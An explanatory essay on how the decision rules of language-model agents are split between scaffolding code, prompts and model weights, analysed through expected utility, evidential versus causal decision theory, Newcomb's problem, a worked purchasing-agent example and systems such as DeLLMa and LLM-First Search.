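# Decision rules written in scaffolding code, and the decision theory of the systems that use them

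## What scaffolding code does and what a decision theory is

Scaffolding code is ordinary software that surrounds a language model. It sends text to the model, reads the text that comes back and acts on it, for instance by clicking a button or running a test. In many AI agents, the code also helps choose what the agent does. A decision theory is a rule for ranking the actions open to an agent, given its beliefs and goals. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which rule is right. Which decision theory an AI agent of this kind follows depends on both the code, which anyone with access can read, and the model's trained weights, because each contains part of the agent's decision rule.

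An agent that shops on the web might run code that, at each step, sends the current page to a language model five times and collects five suggestions, such as clicking "buy", scrolling down, or opening the reviews. The code then prompts a model to rate each suggestion from 0 to 10. Its last line picks the suggestion with the highest rating and executes it. The page changes and the cycle starts over.

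Working agents come close to this. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) drew five candidate actions per step from an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared two ways of choosing among them. In a majority vote, the code executes the action that most samples named. In the other method, an "arbiter" (another call to the same model) reads the candidates and names one without giving numbers. In the robot controller of *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026), a model proposes four movements, each with an imagined video of the result. Each candidate gets three scores between 0 and 1, and the code adds them up and executes the movement with the highest sum.

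The proposer is the component that supplies candidates, and the scorer is the component that gives each one a number or a rank. The selection rule is the line of code that turns scores or votes into one action. Sampling N candidates, scoring each and keeping the top one is called best-of-N. The model and code together make up a hybrid system. In the shopping agent, a programmer wrote the selection rule, and "take the highest" looks a lot like the maximising rule in a decision theory textbook. But nobody wrote down what a rating of 8 means. It might reflect the chance of success, how good the results would be, or only how much the action resembles what a sensible shopper does.

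The selection rule also matters. On 300 tasks across a range of real websites, Lee and colleagues got a success rate of 20.2% with the vote, where a counting rule in the code makes the choice, and 27.4% with the arbiter, where the model makes it. The same model supplied five candidates per step both times. These results come from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### What the model supplies and what the code supplies

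Strictly speaking, a language model doesn't output an action, or even a sentence. For any input text it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). A formula turns these numbers into probabilities, a sampler draws one token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then the probability of drawing it, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the formula, is

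P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the calling program can usually choose. Suppose the sampler has only two tokens to choose from, "click" with a logit of 2 and "scroll" with a logit of 1. At T = 1 it draws "click" about 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. Lowering the temperature concentrates the draws on the token with the highest logit, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) also explains, and raising it spreads them more evenly.

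So five calls with the same prompt can, by design, return five different actions. Some variation is also unplanned, because providers process many users' requests in one batch and spread them over different machines, and both affect the arithmetic slightly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that the probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for the single-letter prompt "x" drifted over two weeks. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such shifts can change the generated text noticeably when the temperature is above zero.

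This blurs the line between the learned and written parts of the rule. At each step the model supplies a spread of possible actions, and the code determines how that spread is used. If the temperature were close to zero, the five samples would be nearly identical, and the selection rule would have almost nothing to select from. A programmer who sets the temperature is therefore setting part of the decision rule, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

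AISafety.info describes a scaffold as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. This definition excludes code that changes the model's internals, such as code for further training. According to *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the code passes the user's request to the model, executes the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results so that the model can continue. Many engineers now say "harness" instead. For example, the documentation for Anthropic's coding product, as cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Some authors use "scaffold" for the material that a programmer assembles in advance (instructions, tool descriptions) and "harness" for the program that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction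 because a running harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents. The distinction doesn't matter for decision theory, so the two words can be used interchangeably here.

Scaffolding code varies in how much of the choosing it does. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven of them mainly run a plain loop in which the model names the next action and the code carries it out. The selection rule in such a loop is trivial, so any decision theory the agent has must come from the model. Other agents use more elaborate selection rules. One generates 20 candidate repairs by default and takes a majority vote, another calls a model as critic to choose between alternatives, and a third runs a full tree search with numerical rewards. *GTA1* (2025) describes an agent for graphical interfaces in which a judge picks the best of several proposals,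 and the judge can be the same model that made them.

### Expected utility, and two ways of supposing

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks rain is 60% likely. She values staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

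The sizes of the numbers matter here, and not only their order. Change the three values to 4, 2 and 8, which keeps the order, and leaving the umbrella wins by 4.4 to 4. A scorer that could only rank outcomes from best to worst would not supply enough for this calculation. (A ranking of the actions themselves would be enough to choose by, but then the weighing of chances against values has already happened somewhere else, out of the code's sight.)

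In general, for an action a and possible states of the world s,

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s, supposing a) × U(a, s)

U(a, s) is the value of taking action a when the world is in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The word "supposing" is harder to interpret. Rain doesn't depend on umbrellas, so the walker can use the same probability of rain for every action. A student deciding whether to study for an exam needs a probability of passing that depends on whether she studies, because otherwise studying looks like wasted effort. It is an open question what else may change with the action. An agent's answer is whatever it assumes about the rest of the world when it evaluates an action, and this is called its supposition.

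Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s), where P(s | a) = P(a and s) / P(a)

This is the probability of s on learning that the agent takes a. It reflects everything the action is evidence for, including things the action does not cause. An agent that follows EDT picks the action that would be the best news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action causes. One common way to write it borrows the do-notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

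EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

Here do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the action to a. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents the situation as a list of equations, each giving one variable's value in terms of its causes. Intervening on the action means deleting its equation and replacing the action with the constant a in the other equations, which otherwise stay the same. This can change variables downstream of the action, but upstream variables keep the probabilities they had before, because an action set from outside is not evidence about its usual causes.

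Sjölander writes both theories as an "argmax", an instruction to return the option with the highest value, and only the expectation inside it differs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, similarly say that the theories differ in how an agent should construct a hypothetical picture of the world for each action. Their own theory adds a third way to do this, in which the agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different output wherever that procedure is running. They also point out that a machine can follow EDT's formula by computing the conditional expectation for each action, then executing the action with the highest one.

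A line of scaffolding code that takes the maximum is compatible with EDT, CDT, and many rules that are neither. These rules differ in where the compared numbers come from. Even DeLLMa, a program that computes expected utilities in code, gets its probabilities from a language model.

The difference often has no effect. If an action is evidence only for what it causes, P(s | a) and P(s | do(a)) are equal and both theories recommend the same action. Their recommendations can differ only when an action is also evidence for something it doesn't cause.

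### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this sort, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this but can't see inside the opaque box.

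| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 90% of the time. Authors mean different things by such a figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as the chance that the agent acts as forecast, given the forecast. EDT needs the reverse: the chance that the forecast was right, given the act. (The two coincide if the predictor makes both forecasts equally often.) Take the 90% in this second sense, and let each dollar count for one unit of utility. Then EDT gives:

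- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one box by a wide margin. With these sums of money, it recommends one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Under CDT the forecast lies in the past, the choice can't affect it, and the chance that the opaque box is full is some fixed number x for both actions:

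- One box: x × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: x × 1,001,000 + (1 − x) × 1,000 = x × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever x is.

People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so tend to get a million. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the reply. Suppose a friend can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. On this view, one-boxers are rich because someone offered them better options, just as business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, though not because of their tickets.

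Many people find CDT more intuitive than EDT in a medical case. Imagine that smoking does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The textbook gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, with cancer 80% likely among smokers and 20% likely among others. EDT then scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it advises a person who would enjoy smoking to give up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that they will get cancer. CDT scores smoking 1 point higher than abstaining. Some defenders of EDT still dispute that it advises against smoking here. Classifying a system does not require settling that dispute, because the classification depends on which supposition the system makes, not on whether that supposition is right.

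### Why software can meet such cases

Newcomb's problem is more realistic for programs than for humans. Other programs can copy a program and run it to predict its choices, whereas reliable predictors of human choices are rare.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The players can't communicate, but they know that they reason alike. Each player's payoffs are those in the table above, with "the other cooperates" in place of "the box is full". If the players' choices match 90% of the time, the expected payoffs under EDT are again $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting. Under CDT, defecting is again better by $1,000.

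Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, observes that Newcomb-like dilemmas are easy to build for agents with copyable source code, and that successful software normally has many copies. Two instances of one purchasing agent, on opposite sides of a negotiation, would face roughly this kind of dilemma. Oesterheld did not think the programs of 2019 faced such dilemmas yet, since their copies interacted only in ways that programmers had fixed in advance, but expected later systems to have more room to choose.

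The same fact makes prediction possible. A forecaster can predict what a program will do by running a copy first, and if the program is deterministic and the copy exact, the forecast is always right. For a hybrid system, the forecaster needs the scaffolding code as well as the model, because the same model may act differently under a different selection rule. Sampling also adds chance. If a system takes one box in 95 runs out of 100, an independent rerun agrees with it about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

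This predictor isn't quite the same as the standard one. For someone who already knew the 95% figure and knew that the runs were independent, one more choice would be no evidence about what the rerun did. P(s | a) and P(s | do(a)) would be equal, and an agent following either EDT or CDT would take two boxes. The choice is evidence about the forecast only for someone who is unsure how the system is disposed to choose, or when the two runs share their random draws. So whether a sampled agent faces Newcomb's problem depends partly on what it knows about itself.

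Some theories evaluate policies rather than single actions. A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent may face. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to formulate functional decision theory in terms of policies, and Oesterheld notes that the best policy chosen in advance sometimes prescribes different actions from those an agent would choose one at a time.

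## Listing which parts of the decision sit in code, prompt and weights

Anyone who wants to say which decision theory a hybrid system follows should first write down where each part of its decisions comes from. Choosing by expected utility takes seven ingredients, and an eighth entry records what can interfere with the choice:

- What supplies the options?
- What supplies the list of possible states of the world?
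- Where do the probabilities of those states come from?
- Where do the utilities come from?
- What determines the supposition?
- What formula combines the probabilities and utilities?
- What selection rule turns the results into one action?
- What can stop or override the choice?

Each answer is marked "code" if a line of the program fixes it, "prompt" if it is in text the program sends to the model, and "weights" if it comes from the model's training. An answer marked "code" should still hold if a generator of random text replaced the model. A price limit in the program would pass this test, but an instruction to prefer well-reviewed sellers would not. Some answers get two marks. Others get none, because many agents have no probabilities anywhere.

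### A purchasing agent

Suppose a household needs a dishwasher part by Friday and uses an agent to buy it. In the pseudocode below, `ask` sends a prompt to a language model and returns the reply, and `number` extracts a number from that reply, or returns 0.5 if there is none.

```
1   offers  = search_shops(request)
2   options = ask(PROPOSE, request, offers, samples=5)
3   options = [o for o in options if o.price <= 80]
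4   for o in options:
5       p = number(ask(FORECAST, o), default=0.5)
6       score[o] = p * 100 + (1 - p) * 40 - o.price
7   best = max(options, by=score)
8   if best.price > 50 and not user_approves(best):
9       stop()
10  order(best)
```

The PROPOSE prompt is "Pick one offer that fits this request. Avoid sellers with bad reviews." The FORECAST prompt is "If we order this, how likely is it to arrive by Friday? Reply with a number from 0 to 1."

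The options come mainly from the weights and partly from the prompt. The code then narrows them, because line 1 determines which offers reach the model and line 3 drops anything over $80. Line 6 sets all the utilities. A part is worth $100 if it arrives on time and $40 if it arrives late, minus the price in either case. The formula and the selection rule are also in the code.

The programmer also reduced the world to two states, on time and late. A part that never arrives counts as late, so the formula still values it at $40. If a dubious seller asks $5 and the model gives a 10% chance of arrival by Friday, the offer scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 41. An honest seller at $50 with an 80% chance scores only 38, so the agent chooses the probable scam. The fault is in the list of states, which is easy to overlook when reading the code. The formula computes expected value correctly, and the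 forecasts may be good.

The supposition is harder to locate. FORECAST contains the words "if we order this", which don't specify whether the model should report P(s | a) or P(s | do(a)). The two are usually equal, but suppose many households run this agent and need the same part this week. A small seller offers it for $30 but can't handle a rush, while a large retailer that can handle one offers it for $45.

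If the model takes the other households' orders as given, it might put the small seller's chance at 0.9, for a score of 64. If it treats its own order as a sign that the other copies are ordering there too, it might answer 0.6, for a score of 46. The retailer, at 0.95, scores 52 either way. So with the same code, the agent buys from the small seller if the model supposes as CDT does and from the retailer if it supposes as EDT does. The supposition belongs under "prompt" and "weights", mostly "weights".

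Published designs distribute these parts in other ways. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents by templates, which are graphs without cycles. Each node is a language model or a tool, and the arrows show which output feeds which input. A template therefore provides part of the inventory, although a list of its nodes can leave out the formula and the selection rule.

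One template, from Arumugam and Griffiths, has one model estimate each action's expected regret (how far it falls short of the best action) and another estimate how much information the action would yield. With K actions, the two models produce 2K numbers. An optimisation step turns these into a probability for each action. The agent then draws its action at random according to those probabilities, so it may not take the action with the highest score.

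### Minimal loops

At the other extreme is the plain loop that Rombaut found in many coding agents, where the code only executes what the model says.

```
1  repeat:
2      reply = ask(INSTRUCTIONS, history)
3      if reply has no tool call: stop
4      history += reply + run(reply.tool_call)
```

Anthropic used a scaffold close to this to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It gave the model a command line and a file editor, and reported that it solved an average of 77.2% of the issues over ten trials. The prompt still contained a little of the strategy, including instructions to use tools, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first.

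| | Purchasing agent | Minimal loop |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Weights and prompt; code filters (lines 1 and 3) | Weights, within the tools that code offers |
| States | Code and prompt | Weights, if anywhere |
| Probabilities | Weights; code if the reply has no number | Weights, if anywhere |
| Utilities | Code (line 6) | Prompt and weights |
| Supposition | Prompt and weights | Weights, if anywhere |
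| Formula | Code (line 6) | Weights, if anywhere |
| Selection rule | Code (line 7) | The sampler's draw of tokens |
| Stop or override | Code and the user (lines 3, 8 and 9) | Weights (line 3) |

The qualifier "if anywhere" is needed because nothing in the loop makes the model compare two actions, let alone weigh their consequences. The model may do so in its reasoning, or it may produce the first command that fits. We can't tell which by reading the code, so for a minimal loop the inventory mostly shows how much we still have to find out by testing.

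Even here, some of the decision is in code. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the format in which a harness declares its tools determines which actions the model can express. The harness also controls what the model remembers. When the history outgrows the model's context window, some harnesses cut the oldest entries and others summarise them. A model may then fail at a task because the harness dropped an observation it needed.

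### How the boundary moves

A search through possible solutions can run in a program or in the model's own reasoning. Chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that it can be interpreted as a greedy search, in which the model keeps extending whichever partial solution looks best by some unknown standard stored in its weights. The Tree of Thoughts framework moved the search into a program, which uses one model call to propose the next steps and another to rate the results, then determines which partial solution to extend.

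Since then, some of the work has moved back into the model. Liu and colleagues note that reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, can often break a problem into parts by themselves, which earlier scaffolds did explicitly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with harnesses that gave them extra tools.

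*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) moves part of a search into the model. At each step, a prompt asks the model whether to continue on the current path or try another. If the model continues, it estimates a value for every available action, and the program executes the highest-valued one and puts the rest in a queue sorted by value. If the model decides to switch, the program takes the top entry from the queue.

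LLM-First Search mostly did better than standard methods on number puzzles and Sudoku. On the hardest number puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini won 79% of games with LLM-First Search and 41% with a hand-written tree search. On the smallest Sudoku with GPT-4o, an older model, the best-tuned tree search did slightly better, at 100% against 97%. LLM-First Search moved the decision about when to explore from code to weights, but left the selection rule where it was.

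Training can also move part of a decision from code into weights. A developer can run best-of-N for a while, keep the winning candidates and train the model on them. The new model then tends to produce on its first try what the old system would have selected. The developer can delete the line with `max`, but its influence remains in the weights, at least on cases like those in the training data. In unfamiliar cases, the new model's output may differ from what the old rule would have selected.

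OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that moved from the prompt to the weights. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompting so that they would not overwrite users' data, and it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without that prompting. The flagship version, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 when measured only on avoiding overwrites, and matched it on completing the task without overwriting anything it shouldn't.

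The model can also write the code. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) introduces "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a harness for the task at hand. Anthropic's documentation describes the harness as a JavaScript program, which a separate runtime executes, that coordinates many subagents (further model instances, each with its own job). If the program contains a line that keeps the highest-rated plan, the selection rule counts as code under the random-text check for as long as that program runs. But the weights produced that line, and they may produce a different one for the next task. An inventory of such a system has to cover the script that ran and should record who wrote it. This is feasible because users can read and rerun the scripts.

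### What laboratories disclose about parallel attempts

Several laboratories have systems that make many attempts at a problem in parallel. They call this parallel test-time compute, meaning computation used while answering rather than in training. Their documents differ a lot in how much they reveal about how the systems turn these attempts into one answer.

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists majority voting, a second language model and a learned scoring function as ways to choose among sampled answers. With the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scorer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This was a research result, and the model available to customers did not include the method. For a later score of 82% on SWE-bench Verified, R&D World reports that Anthropic sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the tests visible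 to the system, and used an internal scoring model to select from the rest. The filter is code and the scores come from weights, but the inventory is incomplete because what the scorer rewards is unknown.

Google's *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes a rule of this sort. The method samples answers at random, has the same model check each for correctness, and selects the best. When this was scaled up, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed OpenAI's o1-Preview on popular reasoning benchmarks.

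Product descriptions tend to be vaguer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the system uses "parallel thinking" to test several hypotheses at once, and Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025) describes the newer version similarly. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI tested Pro separately in some cases because it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says a Pro version is available to subscribers but doesn't describe its method.

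None of these descriptions shows whether a program counts votes, a scorer ranks the attempts, or a model reads them all and writes a new answer. The entry for the selection rule should therefore be "unknown". Other systems' use of best-of-N is not enough reason to list it here.

### Common errors

One error is to copy a framework's label instead of reading its code. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent by Koh and colleagues as using A* search, while Herr and colleagues cite the same agent as their model for "best-first search". These names usually stand for different formulas. A* adds the cost so far to the estimated remaining cost, whereas the best-first search that Herr and colleagues ran uses only the model's estimate for the current state. *LLM-First Search* proposes replacing hardcoded search strategies, but its published algorithm contains both the highest-value rule and the sorted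 queue.

Defaults are easy to miss because they often take up only a few characters. If the model answers FORECAST with a sentence instead of a number, line 5 of the purchasing agent puts in 0.5, and the score becomes 70 minus the price. If that happens for every offer, the agent buys the cheapest one, even though nobody chose that rule. Ties also have a default. Python's `max` returns the first of several equal items, so the agent picks whichever tied suggestion came back first.

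Retries can also change how often each action is executed. Suppose a model outputs calls for actions A and B equally often, but half of its calls for A are malformed. If the harness discards malformed calls and tries again, A's share of the executed actions falls from a half to a third. Zhu and colleagues found that popular tools parse such calls differently, so one harness may accept a call that another rejects.

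The third error is to assume that an instruction in the prompt is enforced. OpenAI's policy on when GPT-5.6 must ask for confirmation during computer use is in the system message, which the model sees before the user's message. OpenAI trains the model to follow this policy and then measures how well it does. Compliance can be very high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of automated attempts to make it override higher-priority instructions. But that rate depends on the attacks tried, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will always comply.

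Some safeguards combine code and weights. OpenAI also runs classifiers, which are trained models, over GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions, and the system automatically stops activity they flag as potentially unauthorised. The stop is written in code, but whether it triggers depends on the classifiers' weights.

Lines 8 and 9 of the purchasing agent block any order above $50 that the user hasn't approved, but only if `o.price` comes from the shop's listing. If the program takes the price from the model's reply instead, a $450 part listed there as $4.50 passes both the price limit and the approval check.

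## When the code computes expected value

The purchasing agent computed an expected value from two states and a set of utilities that its programmer had chosen. A general-purpose program can't have these built in, because its programmer doesn't know whether a user will ask about dishwasher parts or orchards. In *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the language model lists the states and supplies the probabilities and utilities, and ordinary code does the arithmetic and makes the final choice.

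### How DeLLMa reaches a decision

A user gives DeLLMa a goal, a list of actions and context. In the main example, a farmer in California with ten acres wants to maximize next year's profit and can plant apples or avocados. The context is a summary of a government report on the fruit market, with current prices and yields.

The model begins by naming unknown factors that could affect the goal, with a few plausible values for each. For two fruits there were six factors: the climate, supply chain disruptions, and the change in price and in yield of each fruit. A state assigns one value to each factor, so with three values per factor there were 3⁶ = 729 states. With seven fruits there were 16 factors and about 43 million states.

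The model then rates each value on a scale of six phrases from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code looks up the phrases in a table of numbers and scales the results so that they add up to 1 for each factor. The model rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". If the table gave these phrases 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, say, the probabilities would come out at 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. To get the probability of a whole state θ in context C, the code multiplies across the k factors:

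π(θ | C) = π₁(f₁ | C) × π₂(f₂ | C) × … × πₖ(fₖ | C)

Liu, Fu and colleagues assume the factors are independent to keep the computation simple. In reality, a drought would affect yields, and a smaller crop would tend to raise prices.

The utilities take more work. The code draws sample states from this distribution, pairs each one with every action, and shows the shuffled pairs to the model in overlapping batches of 32. The model ranks each batch from best to worst for the farmer. From the rankings the code extracts pairwise preferences and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them, which is a standard statistical method for turning wins and losses into scores. It looks for a score u for each item such that

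P(i preferred to j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

An item that is one point ahead of another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons between the two. These scores serve as the utilities U(θ, a). The code averages them for each action over the set S of sampled states and returns the action with the highest average:

EU(a) ≈ (1 / |S|) × Σ U(θ, a), summed over the states θ in S

Liu, Fu and colleagues evaluate every action on the same sampled states to reduce random variation, but this also means that the probabilities can't differ between actions. The distribution π(θ | C) depends on the context C, not on the action. This set-up is common in statistics. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for instance, the environment fixes the distribution of the hidden state, and the agent controls only how it responds to what it observes.

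The assumption is harmless for one farmer, because ten acres of avocados won't affect the price. But if thousands of growers used the program, each grower's choice would be evidence about the others' choices, as with the households ordering the same dishwasher part.

### What the tests showed

Liu, Fu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 problems about fruit and 120 about stocks. In the fruit problems, the system has to pick which of several crops will have the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock problems, it sees 24 months of prices and has to pick which share to hold during December 2023. With GPT-4 and the largest number of samples, DeLLMa picked the best option in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly.

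The gaps are large, but the tests cover less than their 240 problems suggest. Each set of 120 contains every possible selection of two or more items from the same seven, so the correct answers all depend on one ranking of fruits and one of stocks. Guessing at random would score about 30%. A program that chose the best of the seven items whenever it was available would get at least 63 of the 120 right.

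The advantage also didn't carry over to a newer model. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two variants of DeLLMa on GPT-4o. The variants averaged 31% and 35% over the two sets, while asking GPT-4o directly gave 39%. They were promoting a rival method, so someone else should repeat the comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expected-value formula improves decisions by itself.

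Another result raises doubts about what DeLLMa's formula computes. Liu, Fu and colleagues replaced the model's forecasts with equal probabilities for all values. GPT-4's accuracy on the fruit problems fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Gemini 1.5's accuracy fell equally little, while Claude 3's fell from 40.8% to 32.5%. The researchers conclude that the method tolerates poor forecasts with the first two models. Another possible explanation is that the utilities already contained much of the information about likelihood. The ranking prompt shows the model its own forecasts again, and in one explanation the model put a scenario first partly because a drought was "very likely".

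A utility should measure how good an outcome would be if it happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance of winning $100, and the model values the win at only $10 because it is unlikely. The code then multiplies by 10% again and gets $1. The formula is correct, but the result is not an expected utility because the probability has been counted twice.

### What later systems changed

DecisionFlow leaves out the probabilities of states. The model lists attributes that matter to the decision, such as the severity of an injury when a medic must choose between patients. It rates each attribute for each action and gives it a weight. The program drops the smallest weights, multiplies the remaining weights by the ratings, adds up the products for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Chen and colleagues call this total an expected utility, but it reflects uncertainty only if the ratings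 already do. DecisionFlow averaged 70.7% on DeLLMa's two test sets with GPT-4o.

RaDAgent, which Ye, Cong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rational Decision-Making Agent with Learning Internal Utility Judgment*, learns its utilities by comparing sequences of steps it has tried. A model judges each pair of sequences twice, with the order swapped, and a sequence must win both times to count as the winner. The code then updates their Elo ratings and eventually returns the sequence whose final step has the highest rating. Elo's formula for the expected result has the same form as Bradley-Terry's. The rating reflects how often a sequence wins and does not separate its chance of success from the value of succeeding.

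DeLLMa also makes only one decision at a time. *PlanU* (2025) tested it with a small model on block-stacking puzzles with uncertain moves. DeLLMa beat two prompting methods on two-step tasks but got much worse as the number of steps grew.

In *Bellman Language Models*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) built a customer-support agent for phone problems that takes its probabilities from past cases rather than from the language model. For example, roaming was wrongly switched off in 750 of 1,013 training cases in which customers couldn't send picture messages, so that fault gets a probability of 0.74. Code plans in advance which checks to make, and in what order, to minimize the expected number of customer turns. It then carries out the plan with few or no calls to a language model. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% of tasks alone and 96% with this code.

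Vatsa and Eiers also give some evidence for keeping the formula in code. In a simulated coding task with known probabilities, they asked a model to estimate the probabilities and let a solver choose. The solver did as well with these estimates as with the true values, so the estimates were good enough. The model did worse than the solver when it chose for itself, so its weakness was in using the estimates.

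In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for this division of labour. They argue that the code directing models and tools should hold beliefs about the task, update them on evidence and maximise expected utility, while the models need not reason this way. One of their reasons is that a model's token probabilities don't measure uncertainty about the task. The next word in a program can have a probability near one when it is quite unclear whether the program will pass its tests. They accept that ordinary prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence yet that the lack of an explicit layer like theirs limits it.

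Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, sets a looser requirement. Models may supply any kind of signal, as long as a separate, repeatable function turns the signals into an action. In one test, an assistant had to either schedule a meeting or ask for missing details. When all four details were missing, this split design succeeded every time, while a single prompt succeeded 10% of the time. The split also makes faults easier to find. When the same design did worse with another model, the records showed that the system had correctly identified the missing detail and correctly chosen to ask, but then asked about a different detail. Restricting the question to the missing detail fixed this.

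A designer can follow any of this advice and still leave the supposition open.

### Newcomb's problem in the unchanged code

Suppose a user gives DeLLMa Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the utilities be dollars for now. The model has to name the unknown factors, and there are two natural ways to do it.

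It might name the contents of the opaque box. With no action mentioned, it has no reason to favour either value, so "full" and "empty" get 50% each:

- One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = $500,000
- Two boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000

The code takes both boxes, as CDT recommends, and would do so at any other probability.

Or the model might name the predictor's success. It rates "right" at 90% and "wrong" at 10%. An agent that takes one box gets the million if the predictor was right and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes both gets $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong:

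- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000

Now the code takes one box, as EDT recommends, although the program hasn't changed and the model hasn't expressed any view on decision theory. The model was asked for factors that might matter, and its wording of them determined whether the code took one box or both, a choice philosophers disagree about. A different wording of the request, or another sample from the same model, could lead the code to take both boxes.

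In practice the model might well name both factors. The code would treat them as independent, give "box full, predictor right" a probability of 0.45, and pair this state with each action, including taking both boxes. That last combination is impossible, since a predictor that correctly foresaw two boxes would have left the opaque one empty, but the model must still rank it. If it ranks by the contents of the box, the expected values are again $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, and if it ranks by the predictor's success, they are $900,000 and $101,000.

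The real DeLLMa uses fitted scores instead of dollars, which can also change the choice. If a model always ranks the four outcomes in the same order, the rankings don't show that some outcomes differ by a million dollars and others by a thousand. Suppose the fitted scores are evenly spaced: 3 for two boxes with the million, 2 for one box with it, 1 for two boxes without it and 0 for one box without it. With the states "right" and "wrong", the program then takes one box only if the predictor is more than 75% accurate, compared with slightly over 50% if it used dollars. At 70%, it would take both boxes, although the expected value is $700,000 for one box and $301,000 for two.

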